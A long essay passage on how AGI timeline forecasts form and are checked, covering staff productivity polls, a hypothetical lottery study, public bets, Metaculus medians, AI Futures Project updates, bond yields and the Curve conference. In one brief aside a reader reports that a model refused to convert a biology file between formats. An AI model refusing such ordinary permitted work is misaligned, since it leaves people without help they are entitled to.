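Lab staff may find their own experience more convincing than any index, but that experience is hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is close to Cotra's guess of ten. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

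METR has tried to measure how accurate such impressions are. In an experiment in early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because some of the time saved may be on work that matters little, such as a chart that takes ten minutes with AI instead of hours but that nobody needed.

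METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR suspects its earlier findings had made them cautious, though they may have overcorrected or had different work to do. If caution is the explanation, colleagues affect even what a researcher takes to be firsthand evidence. Two engineers could use the same model for the same hours and come away with different impressions because one's colleagues celebrate every success and the other's ask for controlled comparisons.

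The figures make it reasonable to expect rapid progress, but they leave a lot of room for disagreement about when AGI will arrive. People tend to rely most on others' opinions when the evidence is this unclear. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light was moving. The light was stationary, but it seemed to move because they had nothing to compare it with. When people gave their estimates aloud in groups, the estimates converged, and they stayed close to the group's figure when people later judged the light alone. AI progress is real, unlike the movement of the light, but the exact year AGI will arrive is almost as hard to judge from the evidence. Social influence could easily move someone's forecast from 2033 to 2029, even if it didn't cause their belief that AI is advancing quickly.

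### A study that could separate the three

A researcher could measure all three effects by working with a fellowship for young engineers. When people apply, she would give them a definition of AGI and ask how likely it is to arrive by each of several dates. She would ask similar engineers who didn't apply the same questions, using the same definition. The difference between the groups' answers would show how much selection occurs before anyone moves.

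She would choose 400 qualified applicants willing to live in either of two cities and assign them by lottery. Half would spend a year in San Francisco and half in a city with few AI companies. In each city, half would get a generous budget for the newest AI agents and a monthly briefing on test results, both good and bad. The others would do similar work with older tools and no briefing. The lottery would address Shalizi and Thomas's objection by spreading people who trust trend lines about equally across all four groups.

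Suppose the average engineer who didn't apply gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, and the average applicant gives it 40%. After a year, the invented results might look like this:

| Average chance of AGI by 2030 | San Francisco | Other city |
|---|---|---|
| Newest tools and briefings | 60% | 50% |
| Older tools, no briefings | 52% | 42% |

Selection would account for 15 percentage points, the gap between applicants and other engineers at the start. Living in San Francisco would add 10 points, and the tools and briefings would add 8. The remaining 2 points would come from changes that affected everyone that year, such as news about AI. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about 25 points, comparing two groups of 200 people gives a standard error of 2.5 points, so a 10-point effect of the city would be easy to detect.

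The fellows in San Francisco would also pick up facts about AI at dinner, and the researcher shouldn't mistake the effect of those facts for social pressure. She could quiz all 400 fellows on recent results. If those in San Francisco knew no more than the others but still gave earlier dates for AGI, social influence would be the likelier explanation. She could also ask each fellow for a forecast twice, once anonymously and once in front of the group, to see whether people had changed their minds or only what they were willing to say. A year after the fellowship ended, she would ask again and compare those who had stayed in San Francisco with those who had gone home.

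## Bets and prediction markets as checks

Asking people who predict AGI by a certain date to bet on it costs much less than sending engineers to San Francisco by lottery, which would take years and a large budget. The Rationalists have a long tradition of such bets and like to quote the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called a bet "a tax on bullshit". An engineer who predicts AGI by 2028 because her housemates do loses nothing if she is wrong, but having to bet $1,000 on it would give her a reason to ask herself whether she believes it.

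### What a 25% forecast commits someone to

After Scott Alexander published his forecasts in Astral Codex Ten, a reader challenged him to bet on one of them, a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would arrive by 2027. The reader wrote that, at that probability, Alexander should accept 3-to-1 odds, losing $1,000 if such AI did not arrive by then and winning $3,000 if it did.

At 3-to-1 odds, someone who puts the probability at 25% expects to break even. On a $1,000 stake, the expected gain (25% of $3,000) and the expected loss (75% of $1,000) are both $750. Alexander would have a financial reason to accept better odds, such as $4,000 against his $1,000. Someone who puts the probability at 10% should want better than 9 to 1.

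But the reader wanted to settle the bet by looking at employment, which he thought should be collapsing by the end of 2027 if Alexander was right. Alexander had forecast what AI *could* do by then. He gives only a 25% chance that AI will go on to do half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them. Another reader multiplied the two forecasts and got a one-in-16 chance that half of those jobs go to AI by 2030, for which the fair odds are 15 to 1. (The multiplication assumes that an early AGI would spread no faster or slower than a late one.)

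A bet on ability alone would still need a referee. One reader thought Anthropic's Fable model already met Alexander's definition. Another disagreed, saying it refused even to convert a biology file between formats and still got stuck in loops when writing code. If they had bet on AGI by 2027, they would now disagree about who had won.

### Why a believer might refuse good odds

Bets on AGI can also take decades to pay out. If shares return 5% a year, $1,000 set aside for a bet that ends in 2045 could instead have grown to about $2,500 by then if invested in shares, so the bettor needs much better odds than her beliefs alone would suggest. She also risks her opponent dying or going bankrupt before the bet ends.

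A more unusual difficulty is that AGI might change what money is worth. Let *p* be the believer's probability of winning, *W* her winnings, *L* the stake she could lose, and *v* the value to her of a dollar after AGI, compared with a dollar in a world without it. She should accept if

*p* × *v* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Suppose she puts the chance of AGI at 25% and someone offers her 4 to 1, so *W* is 4 and *L* is 1. If money keeps its value, *v* is 1. The left side is then 1 and the right side is 0.75, so she should take the bet. If AGI makes goods so plentiful that a dollar matters half as much to her, *v* is 0.5, the left side falls to 0.5, and she should refuse. If she expects AGI to kill everyone immediately, *v* is zero and she should refuse at any odds.

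Money could also become more valuable. A programmer who fears the permanent underclass expects to need savings most after AGI arrives. If *v* is 2 for him and he gives AGI a 25% chance, he should accept a bet on it at only 2 to 1.

A refusal to bet is hard to interpret, since a sincere believer may turn down odds that look generous. Accepting a bet is better evidence of belief, although people also bet for fun or publicity.

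### Paying the believer first

A pessimist who bets that the world will end can't collect if he wins. Bryan Caplan, an economist who scoffs at the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, gets around this by having the optimist pay in advance (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). In 2017 he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

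The same arrangement works for a bet on AGI. In the 4-to-1 example, the skeptic would hand over $4 at the start, and the believer would pay back $5 if AGI had not arrived by the deadline. She ends up $4 ahead with AGI and $1 behind without it, as before, but she can spend the $4 while it still has its ordinary value. Ignoring interest, she should accept if

*W* > (1 − *p*) × (*W* + *L*),

which simplifies to *pW* > (1 − *p*)*L*. The value of money after AGI has dropped out, and at 25% the bet is good again.

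In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation if the world survives to the same date. Colburn is in effect borrowing at an interest rate of at least about 19% a year above inflation, because the amount doubles in less than four years. If we again ignore interest, the terms make sense for him only if he thinks the world is more likely than not to end by 2030. Caplan says nobody else had tried to make the bet with him in the nine years after Yudkowsky did.

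He takes this reluctance as a sign that doomers don't mean what they say. If they did, he argues, they would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. That would make sense for someone nearly certain of doom. But a lab researcher with a p(doom) of 10% has a 90% chance of living to repay the debt, so borrowing heavily would be foolish for her.

The skeptic in such a bet must also trust the believer to repay the money years later, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save it. That probably helps explain why the sums are small. A commenter on the forum announcement of *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but conceded that an ordinary bet wouldn't appeal to people sure of doom or utopia, and compared such bets with taking out a bank loan.

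### Marcus against Brundage

The best-known public bet is between Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI when they made it on December 30, 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

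An ordinary adult might manage some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of a new video game within hours. Others are writing legal briefs without inventing cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The hardest are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so AI would have to do at least one of these three.

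Judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet. They can count an unattempted task as a success if it seems feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a reader commented that the prize-level tasks come close to superintelligence. If so, Brundage could lose even if AGI already exists by most surveys' definitions.

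Brundage stands to lose ten times as much as Marcus, so the bet made financial sense for him only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance. If they were right, his expected loss was $16,260.

However, Brundage and Marcus both promised to donate their full sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. Brundage is risking his reputation more than his savings, and his real confidence may be well below the 91% implied by the odds. Marcus's beliefs are even harder to infer, because the terms favor him if Brundage's chance of winning is anywhere below 91%. The two men added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

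The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide, so the result could come as late as 2028. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also forecast that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

### Other public bets and offers

Marcus has had less success getting Elon Musk to bet. In 2022 Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly challenged him to a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Two years later Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, which the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising to $10 million. Musk accepted neither offer.

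*2025 in AI predictions* rates a similar forecast by Musk as mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge. His silence is only weak evidence that he doubted his own dates, because $10 million is trivial for the world's richest man and he had little to gain from giving a critic attention.

Believers have offered bets too. Victor Taelin, a programmer who runs a start-up, said he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast as false.

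A bet can have a clear test and still not settle the question people care about. In 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur by January 1, 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI, and a single training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent. About a year before the deadline, a small play-money market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, gave them an 8% chance of winning.

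Barnett and Besiroglu went on to found Mechanize with Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take a long time and thinks test scores can rise quickly without AGI being close. On his view, losing a bet about test scores would be no reason to expect AGI much sooner.

Bets about the AI business have the same weakness. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one member of the Effective Altruism Forum put $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 against another's $25,000. A crash requires two of three conditions: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. With only weeks left, the member who bet against a crash looks almost certain to win, but someone who expects AGI in 2060 could have made the same bet.

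Skeptics in the press sometimes resent having to bet. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the essayist Freddie deBoer proposed a three-year bet but complained that this was the only way to get people to take skepticism seriously. He would prefer that people judge AI by what it does now. That is a fair standard for claims about the present, but anyone choosing a degree or a pension has to make some forecast, and deBoer makes one himself when he calls the predictions he is betting against very unlikely.

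### Metaculus and its dates

Metaculus, which hosted the question about Marcus and Brundage, pools forecasts from anyone who opens an account. Some users are professional forecasters or AI researchers, but many are hobbyists. For each question, the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

Metaculus users make forecasts but don't trade anything, although people often call the site a prediction market. On a real-money prediction market such as Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so someone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. A Metaculus user who thinks the crowd is wrong can only add her own forecast. She earns points if she is right and sometimes competes for prizes, but she loses no money if she is wrong.

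Awarding points instead of cash has an advantage for questions about AGI, because forecasters have no winnings that could lose value. But a forecaster may wait a decade for her points, so she has little reason to update an old forecast.

The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was around 2031 in early 2025 and around 2033 by the end of that year. On July 26, 2026, it was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes the same reversal among experts. Its host had recorded a video explaining why experts' timelines had lengthened, but they were shortening again by the time he published it.

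The question behind the 2032 date requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car from its instructions. An AI that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't physically assemble the car.

Metaculus also has a question on when "weakly general" AI will arrive, and the median forecast in July was August 2028. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick says that models have met three of the four conditions, leaving only a 1984 Atari game. He credits the three to GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but the question requires a single system to meet all four. A newer model could probably meet those three, so the date may now depend on whether anyone chooses to build one that can also play the game.

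### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published revised forecast dates every few months. Most are for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026 the group focused on a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

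| Update | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All forecasters: probably in 2027 |

The group's December model looked like a retreat. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that its typical dates were May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and that it better accounted for limits on electricity, data centers and chips. The Japanese editor had thought the original scenario was close to fortune-telling. *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (Observer, 2026) reports that the group graded its predictions for 2025 in February and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected.

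AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the real pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. It also explained a simple way to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at AGI companies twice as fast, and that the gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up.

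To get there, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the date would be late 2027. If it doubled every ten months, the date would be early 2030. Much of the disagreement about dates comes from uncertainty about the doubling time, because engineers can't measure their own speed-up very well.

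Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical pace. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They admitted that their model had been wrong, listed possible reasons and moved their dates. Lifland's change was especially large. In August his median for the automated coder was 2030, but by November he thought the harder milestone would probably come in 2027.

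All of them now also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their simpler methods for estimating when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend on one formula, but it does depend heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't fully check. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

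That disagreement would be hard to settle with a bet. Probabilities of 45% and 60% are both close to even odds, so neither side would expect to gain much. The AI Futures forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the labs agreed to a pause in 2027 and no such system appeared, the bet would have to be voided.

Forecasts from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project moved in the same direction in 2025 and again in 2026, but those from Metaculus moved less. Between the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026, the Metaculus median moved about one year earlier, while Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder moved about two years earlier. The model-car requirement in the Metaculus question and forecasts that users haven't updated may explain part of the difference. The agreement in direction only modestly supports either forecast, since Metaculus users can read the AI Futures Project's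 posts and both groups follow the same news.

### What interest rates imply

Bond investors have far more money at stake than anyone on Metaculus. In an essay that won $50,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if those investors expected AI to transform the world soon, long-term interest rates should already be high.

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect to die have less reason to save too. Economists often write the first effect as

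*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in their spending, and *γ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points. Optimists and doomers should therefore both push rates up.

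When the essay appeared, the US government could borrow for 30 years at about 1.5% above inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction within that time. They also compared countries and found that real interest rates were higher where people expected faster growth, as the theory predicts.

A low interest rate is stronger evidence against confident belief in imminent AGI than against belief in a modest chance of it. Suppose investors see a probability *p* that AI will either kill them or make them enormously rich before a 30-year bond pays out. The payment would be worth almost nothing to them in either case, so they should demand a yield about −log(1 − *p*)/30 higher. For a 10% chance, that is only 0.35 percentage points a year, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. For a 50% chance, it is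 2.3 points, more than the whole yield in early 2023.

Critics reply that investors may not have thought about AGI, as most people hadn't at the time. Those who had may lack the money to move such a large market. Chow and his coauthors point out that a believer could bet on higher rates and profit as soon as other investors came to agree with her, while money was still useful. But she might lose money for years before they did.

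Fear of the permanent underclass creates a different difficulty, because it gives people a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. If enough people saved for this reason, rates could stay low even if everyone expected AGI.

Later evidence hasn't resolved the dispute. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But yields would also fall if people saved more out of anxiety, and the sample is small, at most a couple of dozen releases, when so much other news moves bonds.

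### Who predicted 2025 better

Forecasts for the next year avoid the problems of bets on AGI because they resolve quickly and money keeps its value in the meantime. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so Epoch could compare people who expected such machines early with those who expected them later.

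The median forecasts for test scores were mostly good. Respondents predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, would be 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were seven points too high on a test of fixing real software and 20 points too low on cybersecurity competitions. Respondents did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true figure.

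People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder predictions about the tests than those with later dates, but were about as accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Those with the earliest dates might have done clearly worse if the scene's habits had badly distorted its members' judgment of AI, and should have done clearly better if they understood AI much better than everyone else.

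However, the comparison leaves out most real skeptics. The organizers recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter, and 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so the survey mostly compares people who say 2028 with people who say 2035, rather than with economists who doubt that AI will transform anything. One year is also a short test, and someone can predict next year's scores well while being wrong about what they mean for AGI.

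Short-term forecasts can still show whether a long-term one is on track. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date for "powerful AI", but says a more precise forecast, with predictions of what would happen along the way, would have been better. The post restates the forecast in falsifiable terms, describes the progress needed before the deadline, which is now only months away, and concludes that the forecast will probably fail.

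## Conferences that bring skeptics and believers together

Bets about AGI may take years to settle, and they don't explain why informed people expect it at such different dates. In the spring of 2025, Steve Newman, a programmer whose start-up became Google Docs, wanted to know why. *AI 2027* had just projected superintelligence in as little as three years, and Dwarkesh Patel had released an interview with two researchers titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman had worked in tech for 40 years and spent much of every day following AI, but he writes in Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* that he couldn't see how the two forecasts related. He set out to get people from different camps talking, and the nonprofit he co-founded now hosts the Curve, a conference held each autumn at Lighthaven in Berkeley.

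### Who comes, and under what rules

The organizers invite some guests and choose others from applications, aiming for a mix of opinions, professions and kinds of influence. The speakers announced for October 2026 included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the economist Tyler Cowen, the president of the service workers' union SEIU and the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* also lists what guests have in common, beginning with "the expectation that AI will be a transformative technology". This mentions no date, so it covers someone who expects AGI in 2060, but not someone who thinks AI will matter about as much as the spreadsheet.

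Sessions tend to be debates, workshops and interviews, and most speakers hold office hours afterwards, where skeptics can raise points that a panel had no time for. The 2024 and 2025 meetings also included role-playing exercises. In such games, players typically act as governments and AI companies over the next few years. Skeptics can learn what believers think will follow from rapid progress, but they have to accept it as a premise in order to play.

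Some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or where that person works. Mowshowitz writes in *The Curve Bends You* that it became the default for the whole conference in 2026. The rule protects a lab employee from her managers and the press, but the people in the room still hear what she says, and they may be the ones whose respect she wants.

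### Three meetings

Rachel Weinberg founded The Curve before the institute existed. The conference's page for sponsors, *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, listed a planned attendance of 150 and said the event would include "safety, slow down, open source, and progress advocates alike". According to Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025), 220 people attended in November 2024. Mowshowitz remembers accelerationists meeting with people worried about AI, but the journalist Casey Newton found the conference "a bit one-sided" and didn't think he had heard anyone say that AI development should speed up.

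The main lesson Newton drew in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* was that AI's critics fall into two groups that rarely meet. Critics outside the industry tend to think that AI "is fake and sucks", while those who build or study it think it is real and dangerous. He sided with the second group, partly because ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and newer models could answer questions that older ones couldn't. He could have learned both facts without going to Berkeley, so his essay is weak evidence that the conference changed his mind.

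About 350 people attended in October 2025, and their impressions of the crowd conflicted. Timothy B. Lee thought many guests were AGI-pilled and the strongest skeptics were less well represented. Gary Marcus, a skeptic, did attend and sat on a panel with Lee. Understanding AI reports that Marcus argued in a New York Times op-ed around that time that companies should build specialized tools instead of general-purpose models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve* that "everyone here is totally convinced that AGI is coming soon". Mowshowitz, by contrast, writes in *Bending the Curve* that he kept meeting people who discussed the future of jobs, privacy or democracy as if AI would improve little beyond its current level.

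Lambert and Mowshowitz probably had different conversations at the same conference. Lambert spent the weekend debating timelines, while Mowshowitz avoided the subject. When someone in a group of four proposed arguing about it, Mowshowitz said no, was overruled and eventually walked away. Even at an event designed to mix people, guests who seek out conversations about when AGI will arrive mostly meet others who think the question is worth discussing.

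By October 2026 the mood was much darker. Pariser describes a panel that opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the labs' code in early 2027, run most experiments by the middle of the year and set the research agenda by its end. Most people he spoke with seemed to accept this, and thought the cycle would begin in earnest in three to six months unless something changed. Helen Toner was more cautious. She described a "minimum viable superintelligence", an AI that works alone for long periods, keeps learning, and far surpasses people at many tasks while still failing at some. She expected it "soon", by which she meant perhaps five to ten years.

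One influential lab employee told the conference that "we are standing roughly in December 2019", when something strange was happening far away and nobody was sure what to make of it. Others also compared the moment to the start of Covid. Small groups do sometimes notice a disaster early, but people remember December 2019 because a pandemic followed. Health officials also worried about SARS in 2003 and bird flu in 2005, and neither spread as widely as Covid. The comparison therefore can't establish whether a disaster will follow this warning, and because the speaker is anonymous, outsiders can't check how well his earlier warnings turned out.

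### What the guests' pins show

Guests in 2025 and 2026 could answer questions by sticking pins in boards. By Mowshowitz's reading of the 2025 boards, the median respondent expected AI to do 90% of remote work more cheaply than people by about 2031, make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by about 2032, and raise economic growth above 10% a year by about 2038. The remote-work milestone is close to AGI and was then six years away, so the typical respondent fell just outside the five-year limit for short timelines, despite Lambert's impression of the room. Still, 2031 is far earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050.

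The question on the boards in 2026 was when AI would train a superior successor on its own. A majority said within two years, and many said within six months. Because the questions had changed, the answers don't measure how far guests' predicted dates moved between the two meetings.

On a question repeated in both years, guests rated AI on a scale of technological importance, where 8 covers cars, electricity and the internet, 9 covers fire and farming, and 10 means a change as large as the rise of the human species. Most guests in 2025 chose 10, and the only pin in the 8s was a sample placed by the man who set up the board. In 2026 at least five guests rated AI in the high 8s, and the average fell by 0.23 points.

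Guests could see earlier pins before adding their own, and Mowshowitz noticed that the 2025 forecasts clustered. That could reflect simple agreement or the kind of social influence Muzafer Sherif found when people gave their estimates aloud. The lower average in 2026, when the mood was more fearful, probably has more to do with who came. Mowshowitz complains that the more senior guests the conference now attracts follow AI less closely.

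The results of older conference polls also varied with the audience. At a 2006 meeting for the 50th anniversary of AI research, 41% of those polled thought computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought computers would never do it, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that in 2011, nearly half of 60 respondents from an AGI conference expected AGI before 2030. The questions differed, and many of those polled in 2006 may have been students, but no breakthrough between 2006 and 2011 was large enough to explain the gap.

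### Whether argument changes minds

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment far more demanding than a weekend conference in Berkeley. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paired 11 experts who were worried about AI with 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the skeptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially toward the other.

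The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. The answer to even one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this finding because it means that some skeptics had more doubt about how soon AI would become dangerous than about whether it would.

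The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so ordinary conference guests may be easier to persuade. The study was also about catastrophe rather than AGI dates, and it took place when the newest models were much weaker than today's. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the study. No later experiment seems to have repeated it with AGI timelines and current models.

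A skeptic who keeps her forecast isn't necessarily being stubborn, because she has no obvious reason to adopt her opponents' number if she knows their record is no better than hers. The Forecasting Research Institute had also run a forecasting tournament with 169 people in 2022. It scored 38 of the short-term questions in 2025, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

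Some guests at the Curve report changing their minds. Second Thoughts links to a list that one of them, Nathan Young, made after the first meeting. But guests can learn a lot about export controls or teachers' unions in a weekend without changing when they expect AGI, and no published poll appears to have compared their forecasts before and after the event.

### Locating the disagreement

Mixed meetings seem better at showing people where they disagree. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo shared a session with Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped develop the view that AI is a "normal technology", which society will adopt slowly. According to Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve*, both thought that the coding tasks AI could handle might quadruple in size within a year, and that real-world deployment would lag well behind progress in the labs. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement,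 the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Kapoor's side thought it was a long way off, if it would ever happen.

Lambert made more progress over dinner with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Lambert expected AI to take over most of the engineering in AI research within a few years, but not to fully replace researchers in the next five to ten. Greenblatt summarized Lambert's position as saying that better tools will speed up the work, but the growing difficulty of adding computing power will cancel the gains, so progress will feel linear instead of exponential. Lambert thought this was mostly right but incomplete, because he also expected AI systems to become harder to improve as they grew more complicated.

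The argument about whether AGI is near had turned into an argument about whether AI's help will increase faster than progress gets harder, which people can study. This question is now one of the main disputes over METR's report on Anthropic. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration with work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

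Researchers can map a disagreement without bringing the two sides together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to compare what AI optimists and pessimists said on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they differed mainly over causes and predictions rather than morals. The adversarial collaboration reached a similar result after weeks of work. But an algorithm can only sort what people have already said, whereas Lambert could tell Greenblatt what his summary had left out.

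### Good manners

Almost all guests praise the tone of the Curve. In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), Sabrina Ross of Meta says she realized that people who fear AI and people who welcome it often start from the same facts but differ over pace, control and trust. The organizers collected these comments themselves, though they also thanked "constructive critics".

Politeness can keep opponents talking, but it can also hide disagreements. In 2025, a guest who writes as Deepfates told people that he worked for a rogue AI, building technology to help autonomous agents proliferate. They responded with "polite confusion". Mowshowitz later wrote that some strong disagreements at the conference never came up.

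Investors and founders can be blunter with each other. At the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco in 2024, Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, told about 350 of them that one of the industry's main methods, training on ever more internet data, had "genuinely hit a wall". Other speakers disagreed on stage, according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. Many people in the audience stood to make or lose money depending on who was right, which may explain why nobody needed encouragement to argue.

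### Local norms or a year of events

A conference in Berkeley might persuade skeptics more than it exposes the scene to their views. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who attended, writes in *A Coalition For The Future* that visitors to the Bay Area often feel they have been missing something profound. Sam Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, praised the Curve because it "helps DC wonks see what SF technologists see". His biggest lesson, though, was how much the different groups there still had to learn from each other. One panel in 2026 took as its premise that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027, so anyone who doubted that had to dispute the premise before joining the discussion.

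Lambert thought people had begun to treat the sequence of events in *AI 2027* as settled and to argue only about the dates. A skeptic who replies "2045, not 2027" still accepts that sequence.

Still, the skeptics whose accounts are public don't seem to have changed their minds. Lambert left the 2025 meeting confident that a singularity wasn't coming, and Lee still doubted that human-level AI was close. Lee debated Buck Shlegeris there, and Pariser, who was listening, found Lee's case against an AI takeover compelling. Guests also exchanged ideas. Randi Weingarten, who leads one of the largest American teachers' unions, said she had heard dozens of concrete suggestions from people at AI companies and elsewhere, and Ross thought the most piercing questions about AI came from people outside engineering.

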